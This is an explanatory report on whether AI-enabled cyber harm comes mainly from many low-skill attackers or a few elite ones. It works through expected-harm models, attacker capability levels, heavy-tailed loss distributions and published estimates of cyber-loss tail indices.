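# Does AI-enabled cyber harm come mainly from many low-skill attackers or from a few elite ones?

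## Two kinds of attacker and how their harm is added up

Cyber harm is the damage that people do through computers and networks, such as stolen money, locked or destroyed data, and halted business. The people who cause it differ widely in skill and resources. A phishing crew sends fake messages to thousands of strangers every day and takes a small sum from each one who gives up a password or pays a false invoice. A state's hackers may release a single piece of malicious software that disables firms across the world, as Russia's did with NotPetya in 2017. Artificial intelligence (AI) can help both kinds of attacker, by writing phishing messages faster and by finding the software flaws that destructive programs depend on.

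AI developers and governments want to know whether mass attacks or severe attacks add more to total losses, because a test or access restriction that suits one may be of little use against the other. Mass attacks are cheap, repeatable attacks by many low-skill actors, each usually causing small losses. Severe attacks are rare attacks that each cause at least about $1 billion in damage, whoever launches them. Much of the disagreement is about how often severe attacks will come from actors other than states.

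### Expected harm, baseline and uplift

Analysts compare the damage from a thousand small thefts with that from one global outage by calculating expected harm. They multiply the damage in each possible outcome by its probability and add the results, which gives the average yearly damage that a model implies. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research centre GovAI, gives the example of an attack that has a 20% chance of happening in a year and would cost $10 billion. Its expected harm is 0.2 × $10 billion = $2 billion a year. On average, the attack would cost nothing in four years out of five and $10 billion in the other, so $2 billion is not the damage in any actual year.

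Halstead and Righetti's measure covers only harm that can be priced in dollars, so it leaves out political consequences and effects on health. These could matter a great deal when one state attacks another but hardly at all in invoice fraud. The measure therefore probably understates the harm from state attacks relative to the harm from fraud.

Some of this harm would happen anyway. Baseline harm is the expected harm without AI, and marginal harm is the expected harm with AI minus that baseline. Uplift is how much AI changes what a given attacker achieves.

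Researchers use different baselines. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the research organisation SaferAI, starts from a world in which attackers get negligible benefit from AI, estimated using statistics that mostly predate attackers' wide use of the technology. Halstead and Righetti start from the AI that already existed and assume no further improvement. Their baseline includes whatever help attackers were already getting, so a threefold increase in their study is not equivalent to a threefold increase in SaferAI's.

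### Five levels of attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American non-profit research institution, set out a five-level scale of cyber operations, from OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity). Each level describes the people, time and money behind a single operation. Halstead and Righetti add an estimate of how many actors worldwide can reach each level but no higher.

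| Level | Typical actors | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Estimated number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One, with limited professional expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | About 1 million |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| OC3 | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | 100–1,000 |
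| OC4 | Some leading cyber states, such as North Korea and Iran | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | 10–50 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | About 5 |

These counts are rough. They come from a small survey of cybersecurity specialists and forecasters, with 21 respondents in the first round and 17 in the second, and the researchers recruited the specialists largely because they were available. At each of the three middle levels, the top of the range is five or ten times the bottom. Even so, the counts imply about 200,000 hobbyists for every top-level state, and only a very large error would change the finding that hobbyists far outnumber such states.

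These counts also measure capacity, not how many of the million hobbyists ever attack anyone. Each level describes an operation, so a strong actor can run a weak one. An experienced hacker who sends the same crude attack to everybody is running an OC1 operation, and a leading state can do whatever a criminal gang can.

A small number of states can still run many operations. Halstead and Righetti count each state as one actor, however many teams it has. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprint the scale and note that the top cyber nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. OC5 operations are much rarer, limited to the handful that those states give the highest priority.

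### The sum

One way to get from head counts to harm is to split it into four factors, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues did in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the general method behind SaferAI's cyber study. For each tier of attackers:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × mean damage per success

Adding the tiers gives the total.

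The method counts attackers and attempts separately because AI may affect them differently. It can draw new people into crime and help existing criminals work faster. Most attacks need several steps, such as getting into a network, gaining control of it and locking the data. If any necessary step fails, the attack fails, so the probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. Five steps with a 55% chance each give the attack a 0.55⁵, or about 5%, chance of success.

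The product is exact only if the probability of success is the share of all attempts that succeed, and the damage figure is the mean over all successes. Suppose half of a group make 38 attempts a year and succeed in 1.9% of them, while the other half make 2 attempts and succeed in 0.1%. The average attacker makes 20 attempts, and the average success rate across attackers is 1%. The group has 81% more successes than multiplying those two averages would suggest, because the attackers who make more attempts also succeed at a higher rate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own models, in which the number of attackers does not rise as success becomes more likely, although one would expect it to.

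A pair of invented tiers shows how the sum behaves. None of these numbers is an estimate of anything.

| Tier | Attackers | Attempts per attacker per year | Probability of success | Mean damage per success | Successes per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50,000 | 20 | 1% | $10,000 | 10,000 | $100 million |
| Elite | 10 | 0.2 | 5% | $1 billion | 0.1 | $100 million |

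The low tier makes a million attempts a year and succeeds ten thousand times. Each of the ten elite attackers makes 0.2 attempts a year, or one every five years, so the elite tier makes two attempts a year and succeeds about once a decade. The expected harm from the two tiers is identical. The 0.2 counts only attempts at a billion-dollar attack, and the same ten attackers might run hundreds of quieter operations in the meantime.

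Halstead and Righetti use a different formula, meant only for severe attacks. They study worms (programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer) that destroy or lock data. For each class of actor i, they multiply the chance that the class is able to launch such a worm by the chance that at least one member would be willing to, which gives pᵢ. They compute the chance of at least one attack in the year as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where ∏ means multiplying over all the classes, and then multiply it by the damage. They count only the first attack because it might prompt better defences or inspire copycats, and either would change the odds of a second.

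Using the formula makes little difference for events this rare. Two independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, have a 9.75% chance of at least one success. With harm of $1 billion, that gives $97.5 million instead of the table's $100 million. The formula would be useless for the low tier, because at least one success is certain and the other 9,999 would not be counted. Halstead and Righetti also say that, in retrospect, a separate parameter for the number of actors might have been better, because the chance that somebody in a class is willing depends on how many people are in it.

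### What a doubling adds

If AI lets each phishing crew send twice as many messages, the low tier makes 40 attempts per attacker and its expected harm rises to $200 million. Murray, Quarks and colleagues call this volume uplift. If AI instead raises the elite tier's chance of success from 5% to 10%, which is efficacy uplift, that tier's expected harm also rises to $200 million. The low tier reaches the same total if AI helps it attack richer or better defended victims and the mean loss rises from $10,000 to $20,000, which is target uplift. The marginal harm is $100 million in each case.

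The changes add equal harm only because the baselines were equal. If the product of a tier's four factors grows k-fold, marginal harm is (k − 1) times the tier's baseline. Doubling two factors at once makes k equal to 4 and adds $300 million. Suppose the elite attackers had tried only once in fifty years. Their baseline would be $10 million, and a doubling would add $10 million, less than the $20 million the low tier would add through a 20% rise. Estimating the dollar harm from a finding that AI doubles an attacker's success rate therefore also requires that attacker's baseline.

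*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), GovAI's study of ordinary cybercrime, estimates a worldwide baseline and then calculates how much uplift would add $1 billion or $10 billion in damage. On an invented baseline of $100 billion, a 1% rise would add $1 billion, while the low tier in the table would have to grow elevenfold to add the same amount. GovAI's web page for the project, *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, also frames the policy question as a percentage increase, such as whether AI companies should have to act if cybercrime rises by, say, 10%.

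Multiplying the factors within each tier ignores the possibility that AI moves people between tiers. If AI gave 100 of the 50,000 low-tier attackers, or 0.2%, the elite tier's attempt rate, success rate and damage, the low tier's expected harm would fall by $200,000. The elite tier's would rise by 100 × 0.2 × 5% × $1 billion = $1 billion, five times what both tiers caused together before. That is a high estimate, since most thieves don't want to wreck the world's computers. But if only ten of the hundred were willing, the elite tier's expected harm would still double. Whether to count that harm under "many low-skill attackers" or "a few elite ones" is partly a question of definition, because the attackers were low-skill until AI helped them, but their attacks are severe.

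### Why a short record misleads

The two tiers cause the same expected harm, but their loss data would look very different. If elite successes arrive independently at a rate of 0.1 a year, about 90% of years and 37% of decades contain none. An analyst who averaged the losses over a decade without an elite success would estimate the low tier's harm at about $100 million a year and the elite tier's at zero.

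If exactly one elite success had occurred in the decade, which is also about 37% likely, the same analyst would have estimated the elite tier correctly by luck. If two or more had occurred (26% likely), the estimate would have been at least double the true value. The low tier doesn't have this problem, because chance alone changes its ten thousand yearly successes by only about 1%.

Ten years without an event make a rate above 0.3 a year hard to believe, because at that rate a decade would pass without one only 5% of the time. The expected harm could still be as high as $300 million a year, three times the low tier's.

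Measuring what AI has changed is harder still. If low-skill attacks doubled, the change would be clear within a year, as long as someone was counting them. If the rate of successful elite attacks doubled to 0.2 a year, 82% of years would still have none, compared with 90% before, and it could take decades of loss data to tell the two rates apart. By then the AI systems being studied would be long out of use. For severe attacks, researchers therefore rely on expert judgement and tests of what AI systems can do. The hypothetical elite tier is also easier to measure than real attacks, because each success costs about $1 billion, whereas real cyber losses have a heavy tail (very large losses are far more common than a bell curve would allow).

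Secrecy also makes the public record less complete. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This probably applies more to spying than to sabotage, because an attack that shuts down firms on several continents is hard to hide. Even so, published incidents are a poor guide to how many states could carry out such an attack.

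### Why analysts expect different answers

One reason to expect most of the harm to come from low-skill attackers is that petty attacks are already common. A small percentage increase in them adds substantial losses every year, while even a large percentage increase in very rare attacks may add little. AI may also help the strongest states least, because an OC5 operation by definition draws on expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, and a commercial model might teach the planners little.

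Severe attacks can also demand many skills at once. Halstead and Righetti accept that espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure depend on a much broader set of capabilities than writing attack code. In the five-step attack above, an AI system that made one step certain would raise the chance of success only from 5% to 9%. And some of the disasters that people fear are far beyond anything that has happened. Matthew van der Merwe's July 2026 report on the US power grid, which appears on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, sets the threshold for a catastrophic attack at a blackout of roughly a week for around 100 million people. That is about ten thousand times more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record has caused.

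Halstead and Righetti think that data-destroying worms are different, because one step is much harder than the rest. That step is the elite exploit, their term for attack code that needs no action by the victim, gives high-privilege remote control and works on more than 10 million systems. When a single hard step causes nearly all the failures, the result of the five-step example reverses. If one step has a 5% chance of success and the other four are nearly certain, the whole attack has about a 5% chance of success, which rises to near certainty once AI solves the hard step.

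They also doubt that willing attackers are scarce. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected anything from thousands to tens of millions of systems, though better security has since made this too hard for most of them. In Halstead and Righetti's survey scenario, AI enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. By their own count of OC2 actors, that would be 2,500 to 25,000 people, very few of whom would have to act to outnumber the actors at the two highest levels today, of whom there are somewhere between 15 and 55.

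It is uncertain how soon such a scenario could arrive, but according to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, the intelligence agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have jointly warned that AI models with advanced hacking capabilities are "months away" from being publicly available. One weakness of the scenario is that it assumes defenders don't adapt. The AI that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's maker, who can then repair it. Halstead and Righetti regard the net effect as contested and hard to model.

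In the broadest attempt to compare the levels, Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine scenarios, from OC1 phishing to OC5 espionage, and found no consistent tendency for AI to help low-level or high-level attackers more. The study's methods weaken this as evidence that AI helps both equally. Human experts estimated how much AI helps in only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. The researchers also chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to help, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

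Another reason to suspect that the comparison leans towards volume is that SaferAI's method includes estimators' uncertainty about the average outcome but leaves out how widely single outcomes vary around it. Murray and colleagues expect this to understate total risk where losses have a heavy tail, and recommend modelling the extreme cases separately.

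## What a heavy-tailed distribution does to averages and totals

Suppose that two groups of thieves each carry out ten successful attacks. The amounts are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten losses, in thousands of dollars | 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 20, 45, 100, 9,800 |
| Median | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Mean | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Total | $100,000 | $10 million |
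| Largest loss as a share of the total | 16% | 98% |

The median is the value with half of the losses below it and half above. The mean is the total divided by the number of losses. The tail of a distribution is its largest values. In Group B, the tail is a single loss of $9.8 million. If that attack had failed, Group B's mean would have been about $22,000.

The median is steadier, but it can't replace the mean in a calculation of expected harm. Ten losses at Group B's median would come to $100,000, which is 1% of what its victims lost. Real cyber losses look more like Group B's. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) reports a median of $37,740 and a mean of about $12 million for 668 losses in the information sector.

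### The Pareto distribution and its tail index

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, also called a power law. It gives the probability that a loss X exceeds a size x:

P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^α, for x at or above x_min

Here x_min is the smallest loss that the formula covers, and α is the tail index. If x_min is $10,000 and α is 1, one loss in ten exceeds $100,000 and one in a hundred exceeds $1 million. If α is 2 instead, one loss in a hundred exceeds $100,000 and one in 10,000 exceeds $1 million. The mean loss when α is 2 is $20,000. Under an exponential distribution with the same mean, the chance of a loss above $1 million would be less than one in a billion trillion.

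Dividing the losses into tenfold bands ($10,000 to $100,000, $100,000 to $1 million, and so on) shows when the mean is finite. Each band contains 10^α times fewer losses than the band below it, but its losses are ten times larger, so it contributes 10^(1 − α) times as much to the mean. At α = 1.5, each band adds about 32% as much as the one before, so the sum is finite. At α = 1, every band adds the same amount, and at α = 0.7, each band adds about twice as much as the one before. In both cases the sum grows without limit, so the mean is infinite.

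The mean is x_min × α/(α − 1) when α is above 1. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is finite only when α is above 2. When α is between 1 and 2, a true mean exists, but the usual margins of error around a sample average don't apply because they assume a finite variance.

An infinite mean doesn't require any single loss to be infinite, and anyone who averages a list of real losses will get a finite number. As the physicist Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, explains, the trouble is that this number can vary enormously from one list to the next, so it is a poor guide to what the next list will show. (Newman's exponent is one higher than the tail index, so his cut-off for a finite mean is 2.)

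Chen and Wang (2024) explain in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that when independent losses have an infinite mean, their average tends to infinity as more losses are added. They also explain that when α is 1 or less, the average of ten independent Pareto losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given amount above the minimum, so an insurer that swaps one such risk for a tenth of each of ten others ends up worse off.

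### How much of the total comes from the largest losses

When α is above 1, the share of the total that comes from the largest losses follows from the same formula. Let q be the fraction of losses that count as "the largest", such as 0.01 for the top 1%. These are the losses above a size x_q, where (x_min / x_q)^α = q, so x_q = x_min × q^(−1/α).

The part of a Pareto distribution above any threshold is itself a Pareto distribution with the same α. The mean of the largest losses is therefore x_q × α/(α − 1). Dividing by the overall mean leaves x_q / x_min, and multiplying by q, the fraction of losses involved, gives:

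share of the total = q × x_q / x_min = q^(1 − 1/α)

With x_min at $10,000, the results are:

| Tail index α | Median loss | Mean loss | Share from the largest 1% | Share from the largest 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $14,000 | $20,000 | 10% | 3% |
| 1.5 | $16,000 | $30,000 | 22% | 10% |
| 1.1 | $19,000 | $110,000 | 66% | 53% |

The familiar rule that 20% of cases account for 80% of the total holds when α is about 1.16, according to *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013). The formula no longer applies when α is 1 or less, and Newman shows that any top fraction of losses, however small, then accounts for a share of the total that approaches 100% as the number of losses grows.

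At α = 1.1, even a record of a thousand losses can be misleading, just as a decade without an elite success can. The record has a 37% chance of containing none of the largest 0.1% of losses, and an analyst relying on it would then probably miss about half of the expected harm.

### The lognormal distribution

Cyber losses may not follow a Pareto distribution at all. The main alternative is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Losses take this form when many independent factors multiply together. Its mean is always finite:

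mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the loss. The mean is about 1.6 times the median at σ = 1, 7 times at σ = 2 and 90 times at σ = 3. With a median of $10,000 and σ = 3, about two-thirds of losses are between $500 and $200,000. The mean is $900,000, and 93% of losses are smaller than that. So a finite mean can still be a very poor description of a typical loss.

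The two distributions can look alike over the range where most data lie. Between $1 million and $10 million, the lognormal just described thins out at the same rate as a Pareto distribution with α of about 0.77, which has an infinite mean. But the lognormal's tail gets steeper as losses grow, and between $1 billion and $10 billion it matches an α of about 1.5. An analyst who fitted a Pareto distribution to the lower range and extended it upwards would expect losses above $10 billion about 26 times as often as the lognormal implies. Newman lists several quantities that vary very widely but don't follow a pure power law, including the sizes of forest fires, and he advises treating a power law as only one of several possible models. For severe cyberattacks, the choice between models depends on the largest losses, where there are the fewest observations.

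### Why the ceiling matters

Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, point out that any quantity with a maximum has a finite mean. Real losses have a maximum, since a firm can't lose more than it is worth and a war can't kill more people than there are. But if the maximum is far above anything yet observed, the data look almost the same with or without it, and an analyst could easily conclude that the mean is infinite.

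A ceiling on losses makes the mean finite, but when α is below 1, the mean depends heavily on where the ceiling is set. The table assumes α = 0.7 and x_min = $10,000, and counts any loss above the ceiling as equal to the ceiling.

| Ceiling on a single loss | Mean loss | Share of expected harm from losses of $1 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1.0 million | 31% |
| $10 billion | $2.1 million | 66% |
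| $100 billion | $4.2 million | 83% |
| $1 trillion | $8.3 million | 91% |

Each tenfold rise in the ceiling roughly doubles the mean, because it adds one more band, and at this α each band contributes about twice as much as the one below. In every row, the median is $27,000 and about one loss in 3,200 reaches $1 billion. Analysts could therefore agree about all losses below $1 billion and still disagree about whether severe attacks cause a third of expected harm or nine-tenths of it.

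How the ceiling is applied matters less. Taleb and Cirillo object to an abrupt cut-off and propose a formula that bends the tail smoothly towards the maximum. With a $1 billion ceiling, their formula gives a mean of about $0.92 million in this example. Counting each larger loss as $1 billion gives $1.03 million, and discarding those losses gives $0.71 million.

The maximum loss from a cyberattack is hard to estimate. Invoice fraud is limited to roughly what the victim can pay, but a worm can spread across many firms, so no single firm's value limits the damage. Taleb and Cirillo describe a similar problem in reinsurance, where each contract has a cap but a reinsurer may hold many contracts on the same source of risk.

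Chen and Wang are more sceptical of ceilings. They accept that the money in the world is finite, but think models with an infinite mean often fit the data better, and warn that imposed limits can give unstable or misleading results. Where an infinite mean can't be ruled out, they recommend statistics based on the ranking of losses rather than on averages. That is good advice for describing data, but comparing expected harm requires a finite mean, and therefore a ceiling. The best an analyst can do is probably to show the answer under several ceilings.

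### More attacks also mean larger losses

With a heavy-tailed distribution, more successful attacks also mean more very large losses, so it is hard to treat mass attacks as a problem of number and elite attacks as a problem of size. If the losses from N successful attacks a year all follow the same Pareto distribution, the expected number of losses above x is N × (x_min / x)^α. Ten times as many successful attacks therefore produce ten times as many expected losses above any given size, including $1 billion.

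The largest loss grows too. Its typical size is roughly the level that one loss in N exceeds. Setting N × (x_min / x)^α equal to 1 gives:

typical largest loss ≈ x_min × N^(1/α)

Newman derives the same rule. A tenfold rise in the number of attacks multiplies the largest loss by about 10^(1/α), which is 4.6 at α = 1.5 and 27 at α = 0.7. If x_min is $10,000, going from 10,000 to 100,000 successes a year would raise the typical largest loss from $4.6 million to $22 million at α = 1.5. At α = 0.7, it would rise from $5 billion to $139 billion, unless a ceiling limited losses.

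Doubling the number of attempts and doubling the damage per success have the same effect in the four-factor sum, but they have different effects on the number of very large losses. Twice as many attempts produce twice as many losses above $1 billion, while doubling every loss multiplies that number by 2^α, which is 2.8 at α = 1.5 and 1.6 at α = 0.7. So if α is below 1, increasing the number of attempts produces more additional billion-dollar losses than increasing the damage per success by the same proportion.

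All of this assumes that the extra attacks draw from the same distribution of losses as the old ones, which they may not. If AI lets a phishing crew write to more pensioners, each extra theft is limited to what the victim has in the bank, so even a hundredfold increase in attacks would not produce a billion-dollar theft. The assumption is more reasonable if the crew sends malicious attachments to every company address it can find, because some of the extra messages will reach large firms.

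### Two tiers with different tails

Now suppose that losses from low-skill and elite attacks follow different distributions. Low-skill attackers succeed 10,000 times a year, with α = 1.5, while elite attackers succeed 100 times a year, with α = 0.7. The minimum loss per success is $10,000 for both groups. These numbers are again invented.

| Size of loss | Frequent tier: losses above this size per year | Rare tier: losses above this size per year |
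|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| $100,000 | 316 | 20 |
| $1 million | 10 | 4 |
| $10 million | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| $100 million | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| $1 billion | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

The frequent tier supplies most of the losses above $1 million, and the rare tier supplies most of those above $10 million. The crossover is the size at which both tiers supply the same number. With N_f and α_f for the frequent tier and N_r and α_r for the rare one, it is:

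crossover = x_min × (N_f / N_r)^(1/(α_f − α_r))

Here the crossover is $10,000 × 100^(1/0.8), or about $3.2 million. If AI multiplied the frequent tier's successes by ten, the crossover would rise to $56 million. The crossover is even more sensitive to the tail indices. Lowering the frequent tier's α from 1.5 to 1.1 would raise it to $1 billion, because the exponent grows as the difference between the two indices shrinks. A tail index estimated from a small sample can easily be off by 0.4.

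A tier can cause most of the large losses without causing most of the total harm. The frequent tier's expected harm is 10,000 × $30,000, or $300 million a year. The rare tier's is $208 million a year if no loss can exceed $10 billion, but $417 million if the ceiling is $100 billion. So which tier does more harm depends on the ceiling, even though changing it doesn't change any entry in the table above.

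### Exceedance curves and expected shortfall

The last table gives points on two exceedance curves, which show how often per year losses exceed each size. An exceedance curve avoids reducing the distribution to one number, and a ceiling on losses changes the curve only at or above that ceiling. But when two curves cross, as these do, neither tier is worse at every size, so someone still has to decide which sizes matter most.

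Insurers use related curves for natural disasters and, increasingly, for cyberattacks. The risk-modelling company Verisk distinguishes between an occurrence curve, which gives the probability that the largest single event in a year exceeds a given size, and an aggregate curve, which gives the same probability for the year's total. Gallagher's *Do actuaries dream of cyber cats*, a broker's report on cyber insurance, notes that regulators often require an insurer to hold enough capital to cover a bad outcome that has a probability of around 0.5%, or one year in 200.

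An occurrence curve is of little use for petty attacks because a probability can't exceed 1. It would show that a loss above $10,000 is certain this year, whether there were ten such losses or ten thousand. *Catastrophe Modeling*, a guide to the actuarial software Aggregate, describes a version that uses frequencies instead, so it still works for events that happen more than once a year. A comparison of mass and severe attacks needs this version.

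In the two-tier example, the loss in a year has a one-in-200 chance of exceeding about $14 billion, almost all of it from the rare tier. Financial regulators call such a threshold value at risk. It is the same whether the ceiling is $100 billion or $1 trillion, but it doesn't show how bad a loss beyond it would be.

Expected shortfall fills that gap by averaging the losses beyond the threshold. For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, it equals α/(α − 1) times the threshold, which is three times the threshold at α = 1.5 and eleven times at α = 1.1. Chen and Wang point out that expected shortfall is infinite whenever the mean is. A ceiling on losses makes it finite, but its value then depends on the ceiling, as the mean's does. In the example, the average loss beyond $14 billion is about $51 billion with a ceiling of $100 billion and $135 billion with a ceiling of $1 trillion.

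### How a very bad year comes about

Yearly totals with a heavy tail have another unusual property. If losses followed a bell curve, an exceptionally bad year would be one in which a great many losses were somewhat larger than usual. With a heavy tail it is usually a year with one enormous loss. Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2018), in *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, state the rule for N independent losses and a very large amount X:

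P(total > X) ≈ P(largest loss > X) ≈ N × P(one loss > X)

The rule also holds for some distributions with finite mean and variance, so it doesn't depend on whether α is below 1, which is unresolved. In the frequent tier above, an average year costs $300 million. If a year with the same number of attacks cost $3 billion, by far the most likely explanation would be a single loss of about $2.7 billion. An outsider would probably say that year had a severe attack, although the attack came from the tier of common criminals.

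*On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) shows that the rule can fail when losses depend strongly on each other. Cyber losses often do, because thousands of firms run the same software and one flaw can expose them all. A terrible year could then consist of many moderate losses with a common cause.

Whether that is an exception to the rule depends partly on what counts as one loss, and Gallagher's report notes that the boundaries of a single cyber event are unclear. NotPetya was one attack, but a database organised by firm records it as many separate losses. The $1 billion threshold for severe attacks applies to the whole attack, so anyone using such a database has to add up each attack's losses before estimating the tail. Otherwise the largest attacks will look like clusters of smaller ones, and the tail will seem thinner than it is.

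## What the data on cyber losses show

Published estimates of the tail index for cyber losses range from about 0.4 to well above 1, so some imply a finite mean and others an infinite one. The estimates differ partly because researchers have measured different things, including stolen records, dollars lost by firms, euros lost by individuals and hours of repair work.

### From stolen records to dollars

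The best-known early estimate comes from a study of data breaches from 2000 to 2008. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found that the number of identities lost per breach followed a power law with an index of 0.7, give or take 0.1, across different types and sizes of organisation. With an index that low, the total number of lost identities grows faster than the number of breaches. Over a period twice as long, we would expect about 2.7 times as many lost identities.

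An index for records lost doesn't apply directly to dollar losses. If losing ten times as many records costs a firm only five times as much, an index of 0.7 for records becomes an index of about 1 for dollars. Nobody has a reliable conversion rate. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) found no clear link between records and dollars in 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020. Its data came from Advisen, which compiles cyber incidents for the insurance industry from news reports, regulators and other public sources.

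*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) estimated the index for both records and dollars, using Advisen's database and two others. SAS OpRisk Global covers publicly reported operational losses above $100,000. A list of data breaches from the non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (PRC) counts records but gives no dollar amounts. The Advisen and SAS data start in 2001, and the PRC data cover 2005 to 2019.

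The estimates come from two methods, Hill's estimator and rank-size regression. Hill's estimator divides each loss above a chosen threshold by that threshold, averages the natural logarithms of the results, and takes the reciprocal of the average. Rank-size regression ranks the same losses from largest to smallest, subtracts a half from each rank, plots the logarithm of the result against the logarithm of the loss, and takes the steepness of the best-fitting line. In the table, malicious incidents include hacking and theft by employees, while negligent ones include system errors and accidental disclosures. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

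| Data | Losses above the threshold | Tail index, Hill | Tail index, rank-size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, malicious, dollars | 87 | 0.84 (0.67–1.02) | 0.90 (0.63–1.17) |
| Advisen, negligent, dollars | 34 | 0.55 (0.37–0.74) | 0.64 (0.33–0.94) |
| SAS, malicious, dollars | 67 | 0.86 (0.66–1.07) | 0.97 (0.64–1.29) |
| SAS, negligent, dollars | 43 | 1.12 (0.79–1.46) | 1.15 (0.66–1.64) |
| PRC, malicious, records | 572 | 0.43 (0.39–0.46) | 0.43 (0.38–0.48) |
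| PRC, negligent, records | 1,218 | 0.50 (0.47–0.53) | 0.50 (0.46–0.54) |

Eling and colleagues conclude that cyber losses have an infinite mean and variance in most cases. The evidence on the variance is strong, since none of their intervals reaches 2. The evidence on the mean is strong for records but weaker for dollars, because both rank-size intervals for malicious dollar losses include 1. They prefer the rank-size estimates because Hill's estimator came out too low in their simulations.

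These intervals are wide because so few losses lie in the tail. For rank-size regression, the margin of error is about 1.96 × α × √(2/k), where k is the number of losses above the threshold. With an α estimate of 0.90, the interval would exclude 1 only if k were at least about 620, and Advisen's data had only 87. This uncertainty matters a great deal for very large losses. The share of losses above the threshold that are more than 100 times the threshold is about 5.5% at the bottom of Advisen's interval (0.63) and about 0.5% at the top (1.17).

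In the same study, Eling and colleagues corrected for late reports and found that the number of malicious incidents had grown exponentially over two decades, while the loss per incident had not clearly changed. Small losses became more numerous, but they don't account for all of the growth, because malicious incidents also rose in the SAS data, which leave out losses below $100,000. It is unclear whether the tail has changed. The paper's introduction describes the index for malicious incidents as falling, which would mean a heavier tail, but its results for dollar losses show the index slightly higher in later years.

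### A lognormal distribution fits the same data

*IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020), a report on very large cyber losses by the research firm Cyentia Institute, describes ten years of Advisen loss data with a lognormal distribution, whose mean is always finite. The median loss is $196,000, and about 8% of losses exceed $20 million.

Shevchenko and colleagues also fitted a lognormal to Advisen's losses, with a median of $108,000 and a mean of $16.8 million. (The two medians differ, presumably because the studies cover different years and selections of events.) These figures imply a σ of about 3.2, which puts 0.20% of losses above $1 billion. The actual share was 0.17%, or about eight losses, so the fit is good even for losses of that size.

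The two models nearly agree over most of the data, even though this result appears to contradict an infinite mean. Between $20 million and $1 billion, the tail of the fitted lognormal falls at the same average rate as a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.82, close to the 0.90 that Eling and colleagues estimated for malicious incidents.

The two models' predictions differ more as losses get larger. If both predict the same number of losses above $1 billion, a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.9 predicts about 1.6 times as many losses above $10 billion as the lognormal, and about four times as many above $100 billion. Advisen's records include too few large losses to show which model is more accurate, since only about eight of the 4,667 exceed $1 billion. The models' means therefore differ mostly because of attacks larger than almost any in the data.

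Under either model, a few losses make up much of the total. Shevchenko and colleagues found that the largest 0.5% of losses, about 23 of them, roughly equaled all the others combined. The fitted mean is unstable. In their breakdown by category, the recorded losses average about $11 million, a third less than the mean of the curve fitted to them.

### A finite mean in French police complaints

Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, reached a different answer using a very different kind of data. They analysed 208,037 cybercrime complaints made between July 2015 and April 2019 to the Gendarmerie nationale, which polices rural and suburban France. About 70% of the complaints gave no amount or an amount of zero, often because the harm was something like harassment. Among the remaining 60,985, the median loss was €522 and the mean was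 €3,477.

They modelled the body of the distribution as a lognormal and the tail as a generalised Pareto distribution, joined by an exponential section. An algorithm chose where the tail starts. They conclude that the mean is finite, but the sample variance was so high that they think the true variance may be infinite, which would put the tail index between 1 and 2.

The finding doesn't refute the estimates for firms, since the victims are very different. Most of the complaints came from individuals, and 87.5% of complaints involving at least €500 were about fraud. The largest single loss was €8.1 million, which is less than the average loss in Advisen's data. Paris, Lyon and Marseille are outside the Gendarmerie's area, so a large company headquartered in one of them would presumably have complained to a different force. A finite mean is to be expected when most victims are people with ordinary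 bank accounts.

This makes the French data the better guide to mass attacks. Advisen, SAS and PRC, the databases behind the lowest tail indices, cover only organisations, so they leave out thefts from individuals.

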